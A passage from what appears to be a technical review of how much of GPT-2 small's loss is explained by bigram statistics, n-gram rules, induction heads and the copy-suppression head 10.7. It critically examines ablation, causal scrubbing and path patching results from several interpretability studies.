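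One experiment in that paper subtracted the raw embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream after the first MLP, so that neither the output nor any later layer could use it. On the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 long OpenWebText documents, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 nats to 3.044. The subtraction removes both the direct path from embedding to output and the later layers' use of the raw embedding, so a benefit from removing one could in principle hide harm from removing the other. Still, the simplest reading is that the direct path contributes roughly nothing to GPT-2 small's performance, and that any bigram statistics the model has learned reach the output through the first MLP or later layers.

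Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for bigram knowledge in the weights of trained models. They froze a model and learned a mask that keeps each weight or sets it to zero, leaving the embeddings and layer normalisation unchanged. They trained the mask so that the remaining weights would reproduce the bigram table of English web text, with a penalty for keeping many weights. In the released GPT-2 small, a mask that kept about 905,000 of 85 million weights, or 1.1%, produced token-by-token losses that correlated 0.952 with those of the bigram table. More of the remaining weights were in the first MLP than in any other part of the model.

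For a retrained copy of GPT-2 small, they also measured what happens with other parts of the model in place:

| What makes the predictions | Correlation with bigram losses |
|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding only | 0.680 |
| The same, with a fitted linear map in between | 0.921 |
| Best subnetwork of the trained layers | 0.987 |
| Best subnetwork of random layers, trained embeddings | 0.974 |
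| Full model | 0.680 |

The first two rows match the argument about the shared table. Most of the bigram information is already in the embeddings, but extracting it takes a matrix between the two uses of the table, to break the symmetry. The bare embeddings and the full model both have a value of 0.680, but the embeddings differ from the bigram table because they are a poor copy of it, while the full model differs because it uses the context and predicts better.

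The row with random layers casts doubt on the claim that Chang and Bergen found the model's own bigram mechanism. A search through random weights can find a subnetwork that scores 0.974, so the score of 0.987 in trained weights partly reflects the power of the search. Chang and Bergen acknowledge this problem, and they don't claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction halfway through and then improves on it. They respond with ablation results. Deleting the bigram subnetwork from a trained model hurt its next-token loss about as much as deleting a slightly larger set of weights chosen for their importance to the model, while deleting random weights in the same layers had almost no effect. Without the subnetwork, the models they sampled from repeated a single frequent token.

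The weights matter a great deal, but the rise in loss when they are set to zero doesn't measure how much of the loss bigram statistics account for. Setting them to zero also causes spoofing in every later layer.

Nobody appears to have published GPT-2 small's next-token loss with only the embedding, first MLP and unembedding active, which would settle this question. The correlations can't substitute for that measurement, because a predictor whose loss on every token was exactly double the bigram table's would still correlate perfectly with it. Such a stripped-down model couldn't achieve a lower loss than the bigram frequencies of the text it was scored on. Based on Thomas's predictor, those frequencies account for roughly 69% of the drop in loss from a uniform guess, and the remaining 2 nats or so must come from reading more than one token.

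### N-grams as a description from outside

A trigram or 5-gram table uses more of the context than a bigram table. The most quoted answer to how much of a transformer's behaviour such tables capture comes from *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024). The paper treats the transformer as a black box and compares its predictions with rules built from counts in its training text.

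Plain n-grams use the last few tokens exactly as they stand. Nguyen's rules allow three treatments of each context token: keep it, drop it, or marginalise it, which means requiring some token in that position without caring which. The three options loosely imitate what an attention layer can do with a token, by attending to it, ignoring it, or treating it as interchangeable with others of its kind. Each rule then predicts the next token $t$ from a ratio of counts:

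$$R(t) = \frac{\text{times the modified context occurs followed by } t}{\text{times the modified context occurs}}$$

Suppose the context is "the tired dog" and the candidate next token is "slept". With invented counts, three of the rules would give:

| Rule | Pattern to count | Occurrences | Followed by "slept" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three tokens | "the tired dog" | 40 | 10 | 25% |
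| Drop "tired" | "the dog" | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| Marginalise "tired" | "the", any token, "dog" | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

Keeping the whole context uses the most information but leaves few examples to count, and in new text the exact context may never have occurred before. The other two rules match more examples because they leave out the hint that the dog is tired. There are 233 distinct rules for contexts of up to six tokens, and several hundred with seven.

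For each position in a text, Nguyen found the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's, measured by half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probability distributions. He then checked whether that rule and the transformer had the same most likely next token. He trained his main model, which had 160 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Its loss on held-out stories was 1.11 nats, far below GPT-2 small's loss on web text. The percentages below show how often the top tokens agreed over about 22,000 tokens from 100 held-out stories.

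| Rules available | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest match in the training text | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Closest plain n-gram | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Closest rule that keeps or drops tokens | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Closest rule of any kind | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |

The 78% becomes 79% with a slightly different measure of closeness. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the agreement was 68%. He didn't test GPT-2 small. Repeating the study on it would require taking the counts from OpenWebText instead of the model's real training text.

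### What the 79% measures

At each position, the procedure uses the transformer's own prediction to pick the nearest of hundreds of candidate rules, then reports that the nearest rule is often close. Adding more rules can only bring the nearest one closer, whether or not the transformer does anything like them. The result therefore doesn't show that n-grams explain 79% of what a transformer does, although people sometimes cite it that way.

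The table shows roughly how much agreement rises when the context is chosen after seeing the transformer's answer. The longest-match and plain n-gram rows use the same n-gram tables, with up to seven tokens of context. The longest-match method always uses the longest stretch of recent text that occurs in the training data, while the plain n-gram row uses the context chosen afterwards. That difference alone raises agreement from 56.7% to 65.6%.

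The closest-rule method also can't be turned into a share of the loss, because it needs the model's prediction before it can make its own. Even with the rules fixed in advance, raw counts give probability zero to any token that never followed the pattern in the training text. A single such token in the test text makes the average loss infinite, so the counts would first need smoothing. Nguyen avoids the usual KL divergence as a distance measure for a similar reason, since it can also become infinite when a rule's predictions are sparse.

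Agreement on the top token is also a loose standard, because it doesn't compare the probabilities given to the actual next token. In one of Nguyen's examples, a girl named Roxy in a story "loved to climb". Both the model and the best rule predicted "play" after "loved to", so this position counts as a success for the rule, though both were wrong. The score would be the same if the model had given "climb" a probability of 0.2 and the rule 0.001, a difference of more than 5 nats of loss. At a later position, the best rule correctly predicted "climb" where the model predicted "would", and this counts as a failure because the score measures agreement with the model.

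Nguyen himself distinguishes the form of a prediction (whether some simple rule matches it) from the selection of the rule (why one rule fits in one context and a different rule fits in another). His results concern form. He calls them descriptions, and reserves the word "explanation" for an account that would let us predict beforehand which rule the model's output will resemble.

Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different shuffled orders and sampled about 6,000 contexts of seven tokens. Where the five models agreed closely, some simple n-gram rule tended to match their predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training data. Agreement between training runs therefore indicates when a rule is likely to fit, but not which rule or what the weights compute.

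### Looking up longer and longer matches

Infini-gram, a 2024 system by Liu and colleagues, applies the longest-match method to about a trillion tokens of text. It indexes the text so that it can find matches of any length, and predicts the next token from what followed the longest match. Chang and Bergen report that smoothed n-grams of this kind predict the next token fairly accurately when the matches are long.

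Nguyen's table suggests that adding context helps less and less on a small corpus. Going from one token of context to three adds 18.7 points of agreement, while going from five to seven adds 2.1. Longer contexts are more informative but less likely to have occurred before, a problem that only more text can reduce.

A lookup model with a trillion tokens is a poor candidate for how GPT-2 small works, however well it predicts. GPT-2 small was trained on roughly ten billion tokens, or about 80 for each of its parameters, so it can't be storing the long matches that make lookup accurate, except for passages it saw many times. When the two models make the same prediction, they must usually compute it in different ways.

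An easier way to measure the loss on short contexts is to show the transformer only the last few tokens. Nguyen did this for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for ten passes over TinyStories. As the model overfitted, its losses with two to seven tokens of context rose, even on the training stories. He interprets this as a sign that memorising long passages displaced the statistics of shorter ones. Truncating GPT-2 small's context in the same way would show how fast its loss falls with each extra token. However, the measured losses would reflect everything the model can do with those tokens, including grammar and generalisation that no table of counts contains.

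### How the statistics get into the weights

Part of the evidence that models learn n-gram statistics, rather than merely resembling them, comes from how their predictions change during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Chang and colleagues on five models of GPT-2 small's size that differed only in their random seeds. Their predictions correlated most with single-token frequencies early in training, then with longer and longer n-grams. Nguyen's models went through a similar sequence. Their predictions first approached the rules with four or fewer tokens of context and later moved away from them, but were still approaching the rules with six and seven tokens when training ended.

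*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) approximates the gradients of attention-based models at the start of training. It derives formulas that express the early weights as simple combinations of bigram statistics, a measure of which tokens are interchangeable, and a mapping from context. The formulas apply only to the early stage of training.

In trained models, the most direct evidence about components smaller than a layer comes from single neurons. According to Chang and Bergen's summary, a 2024 paper by Voita and colleagues found MLP neurons in every layer that respond to specific tokens and raise the scores of tokens that commonly come next. Each such neuron is a readable piece of a bigram table. Their presence in every layer makes it less clear that the table sits mainly in the first MLP. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of GPT-2 small's loss these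 neurons account for. Some attention heads detect n-grams that recur within the current text, but this is closely related to induction and doesn't rely on training-set counts in the same way.

A subnetwork that makes bigram predictions can still be found after the full model has moved past them. In the retrained GPT-2 small, Chang and Bergen found that the match between the best bigram subnetwork and the bigram table peaked more than a thousand training steps after the full model's predictions had begun to move away from that table. After the peak, the subnetwork needed more weights to match the table equally well. In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion parameters, 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that training gradually reuses the bigram weights for subtler predictions. If they are right, a trained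 model has no separate bigram part, and ablating the bigram weights to measure their share of the loss will also remove some of the subtler predictions.

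## How much of the loss does induction account for, and how well is induction understood?

Bigram statistics leave roughly 2 nats of GPT-2 small's performance unexplained, which the model must get from earlier context. In induction, the best-studied way of using that context, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs, and GPT-2 small has heads that behave the same way. The high percentages that people quote for induction measure how well we can describe what induction heads compute, not how much the heads reduce loss, and they come from a much smaller model.

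### How "Mrs. Durs" leads to "ley"

Mr. Dursley appears early in the first Harry Potter book, and a few sentences later the text reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model now has to predict "ley". The token "urs" alone is little help because it occurs in many words, but the full name is already in the context, and two attention heads in different layers can use it to predict "ley".

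The earlier of the two is a previous-token head. At each position it attends to the position just before it and writes a vector that identifies the token there. At the first "ley", this head adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token is "urs".

The later one is the induction head, which does its work at the second "urs". Like every attention head, it scores each earlier position $j$ against the current position $i$ by multiplying a query by a key:

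$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The 64 is the size of a head in GPT-2 small. The query, $W_Q x_i$, encodes the current token, "urs". The key, $W_K x_j$, encodes what the previous-token head wrote at position $j$. The query and key match at the first "ley", so that position gets a high score and, after the softmax, most of the head's attention. The value, $W_V x_j$, encodes "ley" itself, and $W_O$ converts it into a vector that raises the logit of "ley".

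Without the previous-token head, the residual stream at the first "ley" would contain only "ley" and its position, so no choice of $W_K$ could pick out that position based on the "urs" before it. Induction therefore needs heads in two layers, which is why one-layer models don't develop it, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) points out.

Unlike a stored table of bigrams, the rule works for any pair of tokens, including names that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Using random tokens excludes heads that merely favour earlier words that would fit the sentence. The definition doesn't depend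 on how the head finds the right position, so it also covers heads in large models whose wiring nobody has traced.

### How often could copying help?

The best available figure for how often induction could apply comes from *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025). They trained two models of about a billion parameters on the Pile, a large open text collection that includes source code. They trained one normally, and for the other, called Hapax, they left out the loss at every position where the last two tokens had already appeared together earlier in the context. This excluded 31.7% of positions. A looser version that also counted pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space, excluded 52.5%.

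Şahin and colleagues describe the 31.7% as the positions that induction could have predicted correctly by copying. It is better read as an upper limit, because a position counts even if its token pair has appeared only once before. Suppose "of" has appeared twenty times in a document and "the" followed it three times. If "the" also follows the next "of", that position counts, but copying equally from all twenty places would give "the" only 15% of the weight.

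A share of positions also isn't a share of the loss. If $c$ is the share of copyable positions, $g$ the average loss that induction saves there, and $h$ the average loss that it adds everywhere else, then

$$\text{loss saved per token} = c\,g - (1-c)\,h$$

The saving $g$ can be small because many repeated pairs are easy to predict without induction. Suppose induction lowers the loss on "York" after "New" from 0.3 to 0.1 nats, and the loss on "ley" after "urs" from 4.6 to 0.2. One repetition of the rare name then saves as much as 22 repetitions of "New York". The harm $h$ arises when a phrase recurs with a different ending, as when "Newport Jazz" follows "Newport Folk".

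The 31.7% figure may also be too high for GPT-2 small's own text. Source code repeats itself more than ordinary prose does. Şahin and colleagues also used the training configuration of the Pythia models, which read 2,048 tokens at a time. GPT-2 small reads at most 1,024, so it has fewer earlier pairs to match.

The looser 52.5% would matter if heads could match tokens that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models do this, and give examples such as word-by-word translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that several models of around 7 billion parameters partly divide the work between heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token-copying heads did not affect the model's ability to supply synonyms, although that ability was poor to start with. In Pythia-6.9b, the same ablation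 also made the model worse at translation and synonyms. The paper suggests that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on far less text, about 0.3 trillion tokens. GPT-2 small trained on roughly a thirtieth of that, so a clean split there seems unlikely.

### Losses early and late in a document

Much of the case for induction's importance rests on a different measure, the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Olsson and colleagues use it to score in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a document. In the models they studied, this score rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while induction heads were forming. They argue that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, and rate the evidence as strong in small attention-only models, medium but still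 causal in small models with MLPs, and correlational in large models.

Even if they are right, the score can't be converted into a share of the loss. The score is the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at a later one, so it leaves out everything the model has achieved by the 50th token. An ablation that damages predictions can raise the score by increasing the early loss more than the late one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most of the other attention heads appears to increase in-context learning.

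Results from the Hapax model support the link between the score and literal copying. Hapax repeated random sequences 66% less accurately than the normal model, and its score over all positions became negative, meaning its loss was higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. At positions that copying can't predict, its losses were slightly lower than the normal model's. Most of the measured gain from a longer context in these models therefore seems to come from repeated phrases. The negative score somewhat overstates the effect, because Hapax received no training signal from positions where a pair recurred and so learned that pairs don't recur. Şahin and colleagues found that it grew worse at repeating natural text as training went on.

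### What GPT-2 small loses without its induction heads

The most direct measurement on GPT-2 small is in Wang (2026), *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. This is a different Wang from the first author of the Mary-and-John study. Wang fed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and picked the five heads whose attention best fitted the induction pattern. Two are in layer 5, one is in layer 6 and two are in layer 7, counting from zero. The model's loss was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the copy, so having seen the tokens before lowered the loss by 12.40 nats.

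Wang then replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and measured the damage on repeated random tokens and on natural text (32 sequences of 256 tokens from the Pile). The larger group in the table is 30 heads, including the five induction heads, that Wang found from the weights alone by checking which heads write in directions that other heads read from.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Share of the gain from repetition destroyed | Rise in loss on natural text (nats) |
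|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| One previous-token head in layer 4 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| The group without the induction heads | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| The whole group of 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

The five induction heads reduce GPT-2 small's loss on natural text by about 0.09 nats. That is about 1% of the model's improvement over a uniform guess, and about 4% of its 2.2-nat improvement over Thomas's predictor, which sees only the current token. Both percentages are rough, because the losses come from different texts and Wang's sample holds only about 8,000 tokens. If 31.7% of the positions in this sample were copyable and the heads did no harm elsewhere, they would reduce the loss by 0.28 nats on average at each copyable position. Sequences as short as this sample's 256 tokens probably contain fewer repeats, which would make the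 reduction per copyable position larger than 0.28 nats and the total reduction smaller than in full-length documents.

The 0.09 is probably also too low because other heads partly take over when these five are removed. On the repeated random tokens, removing the induction heads raised the loss on the second block to 7.65 nats, still well below the 12.51 of the first block. The table gives some idea of the size of this backup effect on natural text. Removing the five heads raises the loss by 0.09 nats if the rest of the group is intact, but by 0.20 if the rest is already gone (from 0.31 above normal to 0.51). This range is roughly 4% to 9% of the gap in loss between the current-token predictor and the full model.

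The 0.51 for the whole group is too high to attribute to induction, because the group includes two of the Name Mover Heads from the Mary-and-John circuit and makes up a fifth of the model's heads. Wang found that removing random groups of the same size destroyed a median of 1.9% of the gain from repetition, but that comparison measures copying, not natural-text loss. Interventions that destroy most of the copying can differ greatly in their effect on natural-text loss. In another of Wang's experiments, deleting two directions from GPT-2 small's residual stream destroyed 92.3% of the gain from repetition and raised natural-text loss by 1.6 nats, far more than removing the whole group did, even though the group carries out nearly all of the copying.

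In larger models the backup is so strong that the same test detects almost none of the induction. Removing the top five induction heads eliminated only 4.7% of the gain in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large.

### Heads that matter for reasons other than induction

Removing one head at a time can point to the wrong heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, prompted GPT-2 small with four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and measured the probability it gave the fourth word. The model got 99.5% of these right, with an average loss of 0.83 nats. Huang then set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn. The five heads with the largest effects were in layers 0, 1 and 11, and none was among Wang's five induction heads.

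There are two likely reasons. Backup heads hide the effect of removing a single induction head, and zero ablation exaggerates the effect of early heads, since their output feeds into every later layer. Huang's control task supports the second reason. Removing these five heads one at a time raised the loss on the copying task by an average of 0.41 nats, but it also raised the loss on simple addition problems by about 0.27. In a larger rerun, Huang couldn't distinguish the heads' advantage on copying from chance, and so doesn't claim that these heads carry out induction.

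The same paper describes an error in an earlier ablation program. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed all twelve heads together. The faulty and corrected versions gave essentially unrelated effects (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A published loss increase for "head 5.1" is therefore reliable only if the code removed that head correctly.

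Besides raising the copied token's logit, induction heads in GPT-2 small affect entropy neurons, which adjust how confident the model's output is without favouring a particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that ablating the heads substantially lowered the activation of most of the entropy neurons it examined. Replacing the heads' output with its average during induction, which contains no information about the specific token, kept the neurons about as active as they normally are. The researchers take this as a sign that the heads also send a generic signal that a repetition is under way. If so, part of the loss reduction from induction heads comes from the model becoming more confident when it copies, and a description of copying alone would leave that part out.

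### How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Ablating a head measures its importance without testing any claim about how it works. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test such claims, and Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, set out the procedure:

1. Write the model as a graph of computations, in as much detail as the hypothesis needs. To test the account of induction, for example, researchers have to separate a head's query, key and value.
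2. Write the hypothesis as a second, simpler graph, and state which part of the model each of its nodes corresponds to.
3. Give every route through the model its own copy of the input, so that the input along one route can change while the others stay the same.
4. Work backwards from the output and swap in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this shouldn't matter.
5. Run the model with all the swaps in place and compare its loss with the original loss.

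Step 4 allows two kinds of swap. Suppose a model reads three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one of its nodes computes only whether the first number is greater than 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), the method can replace that node's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If some other route is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the method can feed any input into that route. It makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is true, the loss should stay about the same. A vague hypothesis is easier to pass because it permits few swaps.

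Apart from one refinement in an appendix, Redwood's induction experiments used only the unrestricted kind of swap. Each hypothesis listed the routes that matter, and the experiments took whatever travelled along other routes from one other randomly chosen text. This tests where the induction heads get their information, but not what function they compute from it.

### Redwood's test on a two-layer model

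These experiments used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, not GPT-2 small. Redwood identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second, and scored the model on held-out OpenWebText.

The researchers also preselected the tokens. For each pair of adjacent tokens A and B in the text, they compared a plain bigram prediction with one adjusted for the current document. If B had followed A $m$ times earlier in the document and something else had followed A $n$ times, the adjusted prediction was

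$$p(B \mid A) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_{\text{bigram}}(B \mid A)}{1 - p_{\text{bigram}}(B \mid A)} + \beta\,(m - n)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta = 2$, for example, a bigram probability of 1% becomes about 36% if B followed A both times that A appeared. Redwood kept a token A if, averaged over the text, the adjusted prediction had a lower loss after it than the bigram prediction by at least a small margin. The selection depended only on the current token, so it included places where copying gives the wrong answer. But it favoured tokens after which copying tends to help.

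The model's loss on the selected tokens was 0.160 nats. When the two induction heads ran on a different text than the rest of the model, the loss rose to 0.213. The experiment's percentages are shares of this 0.053-nat gap, so an explanation that scores 35% has a loss of about 0.194. A loss of 0.160 is surprisingly low for such a small model, given that GPT-2 small averages 3.12 on OpenWebText, possibly because the average counts the unselected tokens as zero. That would shrink all the losses in proportion and leave the percentages unchanged.

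The naive hypothesis, the account given above for "Mrs. Durs", holds that the induction heads' queries come only from the embedding of the current token, their keys only from the previous-token head, and their values only from the embedding of the token to be copied. These claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap when tested one at a time, but 35% when tested together. Redwood had asked some of the researchers who proposed the mechanism in the induction-heads paper to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right.

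Redwood then extended the list of routes in several steps.

**Typical attention in the first layer.** Heads in the first layer often attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way. The induction heads may have adapted to reading this changed representation as well as the raw embedding. The refined hypothesis therefore includes the output of all first-layer heads in the induction heads' input, but computes that output using attention patterns from the other text, so that only typical attention counts. This raised the score to 62%.

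The induction heads seem to respond more strongly when two or more tokens match. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match their earlier occurrences. Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens gave 76%.

Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier occurrence of the current token, such as each "Democratic" in an article about politics. Their attention therefore varies from text to text, and swapping it between texts hurts performance. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact gave a score of 91%, but that hypothesis is weak because it no longer specifies what the four heads do.

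In the first layer, all copies of a token have the same content, so attending to several copies has nearly the same result as attending to the token itself. Redwood tested a more specific version that replaced the three heads with the rule "attend only to the current token" and took whatever the rule missed from the other text. This version scored 86%.

The introduction to Redwood's account of these experiments gives the final figure as 89%, not 86%. The 89% matches a refinement in the appendix, which covers positions where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips them and attends to "I". The refinement sorts positions into typical and atypical using a few rules about quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops, and swaps the head's attention only between positions of the same type.

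| What the induction heads read | Query | Key | Value | All three together | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Plus typical first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Same-token heads replaced by a rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
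| Plus rules for atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The last column is calculated from the others and isn't Redwood's. In every row the joint score is within two points of the product. This is roughly what we would expect if induction needs an accurate query, key and value together, so that an error in any of them removes its own fraction of the benefit. It also explains why three claims that each look at least half right combine into a poor explanation.

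The naive account is nearly right about the values, because the heads do copy the token they attend to, but it is badly wrong about the queries. Where the heads attend is harder to explain, because in this model it depends on several heads and more than one preceding token. The hypothesis behind the 86% figure is also incomplete, since it specifies which tokens and heads feed the queries and keys but not how the heads combine them into a score.

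### The same heads scored on every token

Redwood noted that scores were lower when the experiments covered all tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran experiments on all tokens in 2023 using path patching. In this method, the hypothesis is a list of important routes, and all other routes receive input from a second text. Their model appears to be the same as Redwood's, since it has the same architecture and the same heads play the same roles. They used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 held-out OpenWebText documents and compared absolute differences in loss at each token, so that gains and losses would not cancel out.

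| Roughly equivalent hypotheses | Causal scrubbing, selected tokens | Path patching, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 35% | 28.2% |
| Plus typical or same-position first-layer attention | 62% | 48.6% |
| Plus the last three tokens | 76% | 55.2% |
| Plus parroting | not tested | 73.5% |

The path-patching researchers found the last improvement to their explanation by looking at where it failed. They coloured each word of the article about the two Newport festivals according to whether the scrubbed model had a higher or lower loss on it than the original. The scrubbed model had a lower loss on "Jazz", as weaker copying should produce. But induction couldn't explain its higher loss on tokens such as "Bat", from the surname Batiste, and "Newport" when they recurred, because the tokens before them were different from the first time.

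Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that one of the two induction heads also does what they call parroting. A word, especially a name, is more likely to appear in a document if it has already appeared there, whatever comes before it. The head can use this by attending to earlier tokens in proportion to how often such tokens recurred in the training text. In one document it attended to "Brazil" and "UFC" from many positions. Parroting depends on the candidate token rather than the token before it, so the explanation has to include the routes by which the candidate token influences the head's keys. Adding these routes raised the score from 55.2% to 73.5%.

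This affects how to read all the ablation results, including those for GPT-2 small. Ablating an "induction head" removes everything the head does, and in this two-layer model a good part of that is parroting, a cruder kind of copying. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the 0.09 nats in GPT-2 small comes from parroting.

The choice of tokens probably accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also scored their three-token hypothesis on the tokens Redwood had selected, and it explained about 76%, the same as Redwood's figure for its equivalent hypothesis. Taking absolute differences therefore seems to have changed the score very little on those tokens. On a third set, of uncommon tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, the same hypothesis explained about 46%, leaving 0.777 of 1.444 nats unexplained. Parroting should help on these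 tokens, and the all-token score includes them.

The all-token percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because the paper gives two baselines for all tokens, 0.702 and 0.432 nats, without explaining the difference. With the reported error of 0.244, the three-token hypothesis would score 65% using the first baseline and 44% using the second, but the published score is 55.2%.

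### From two layers to twelve

For each of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small, Wang's analysis of the weights ranks the same previous-token head in layer 4 first among all the heads whose output could feed its keys. The wiring in Elhage and colleagues' two-head account is therefore present. But removing that layer 4 head destroyed only 1.9% of the gain from repetition, whereas in the simplest account it would have destroyed nearly all of it. Other heads must supply the same information, and the MLPs contribute too. Ablating the 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) that Wang's weight analysis ranked highest as inputs to the induction heads destroyed 19.5% of the gain, while ablating random sets of the same size destroyed a median of 0.1%.

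Attention patterns are also imperfect evidence that a head performs induction. Şahin and colleagues transplanted the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model into a copy with random weights. Several untrained heads in later layers immediately attended somewhat more in the induction pattern, and these were among the heads that later became the trained model's strongest induction heads. In the Hapax model, six of the ten heads with the strongest induction pattern lowered the probability of the token that induction would copy. A search of GPT-2 small for heads with that pattern could likewise find heads that don't copy.

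No published experiment appears to have applied causal scrubbing or path patching to GPT-2 small's induction heads on web text, so there are no figures for that model comparable to the 86% and 73.5%. If an account of its induction heads matched Redwood's 86%, it would explain about 0.08 to 0.17 nats per token, since induction contributes about 0.09 to 0.20 nats.

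## How much do the circuits found inside GPT-2 small account for?

Copying from earlier in a text often gives the wrong answer, and GPT-2 small has a few attention heads that lower the scores of copied tokens. One of them, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero), has the most complete published explanation of any part of the model on general web text. Researchers traced most of the model's other circuits on sentences generated from templates. The published percentages are all high, but the one for head 10.7 is a share of that head's effect, and each of the others is a share of the model's performance on one kind of sentence.

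### Why "love" doesn't follow "love and"

Given the words "All's fair in love and", the layers of GPT-2 small before layer 10 predict "love" as the next token, because they copy it from earlier in the sentence. Head 10.7 corrects this. At "and", it attends back to "love", because that is the token the model is currently predicting, and writes a vector that lowers its logit, so the model predicts "war" instead. When McDougall, Conmy and Rushing ablated the head, the model completed the proverb with "love". *Copy Suppression*, the study they led, gives similar cases from OpenWebText, such as an article about users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", where the head keeps the model from predicting "Adobe" twice in a row.

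The head's weights fit this account. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of" and "the". The researchers also calculated which token would draw the most attention if the model were predicting only one given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. This doesn't seem to be only because GPT-2 small uses one table for embedding and unembedding, which could let the head simply match similar vectors. When the researchers built the query from the current token instead of the predicted one, the matching token typically ranked dozens of places down.

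On real text, half of the head's reduction in loss comes from the 5% of positions where it helps most. In 80% of the positions the researchers sampled from this group, the model was already predicting a token from the context, and the head attended strongly to that token and lowered its logit.

### An ablation that keeps only one behaviour

To measure how much of the head's work is copy suppression, the researchers built an ablation that deletes everything else. At each position it does two things:

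1. It ranks the earlier tokens by how strongly the model predicts each of them as the next token, just before the head acts. It keeps what the head takes from the top 5% and replaces the rest with averages.
2. For each token it keeps, it retains only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit.

The ranking in step 1 uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to see which tokens it favours at that point. In "All's fair in love and", all that survives of the head is the push against "love". The score compares the model's predictions under this ablation with its predictions when the head's direct effect on the output is replaced by its average:

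$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{copy suppression only})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{head's direct effect averaged out})}$$

Copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect, averaged over OpenWebText. Step 1 alone leaves 95.2% of the effect and step 2 alone leaves 81.1%. In the 1% of positions where the head has the largest effect, copy suppression explains 88.1%.

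This figure is a share of a KL divergence, not of a loss. The same experiment recovers 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if the researchers take the absolute change at each token before averaging. The net figure is higher because the head raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on, and the errors partly cancel. On the 1% of tokens where the head changes the loss most, the absolute measure is 73.3%, so the low overall score comes mainly from the many tokens where the head has little effect.

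McDougall and colleagues point out that KL divergence can miss changes in loss because it mostly reflects tokens that already had a high probability. If a head halves the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.0005, the loss rises by 0.69 nats while the KL divergence rises by less than 0.001. Their ablation excludes such cases by design, because it keeps only tokens that the model was already predicting.

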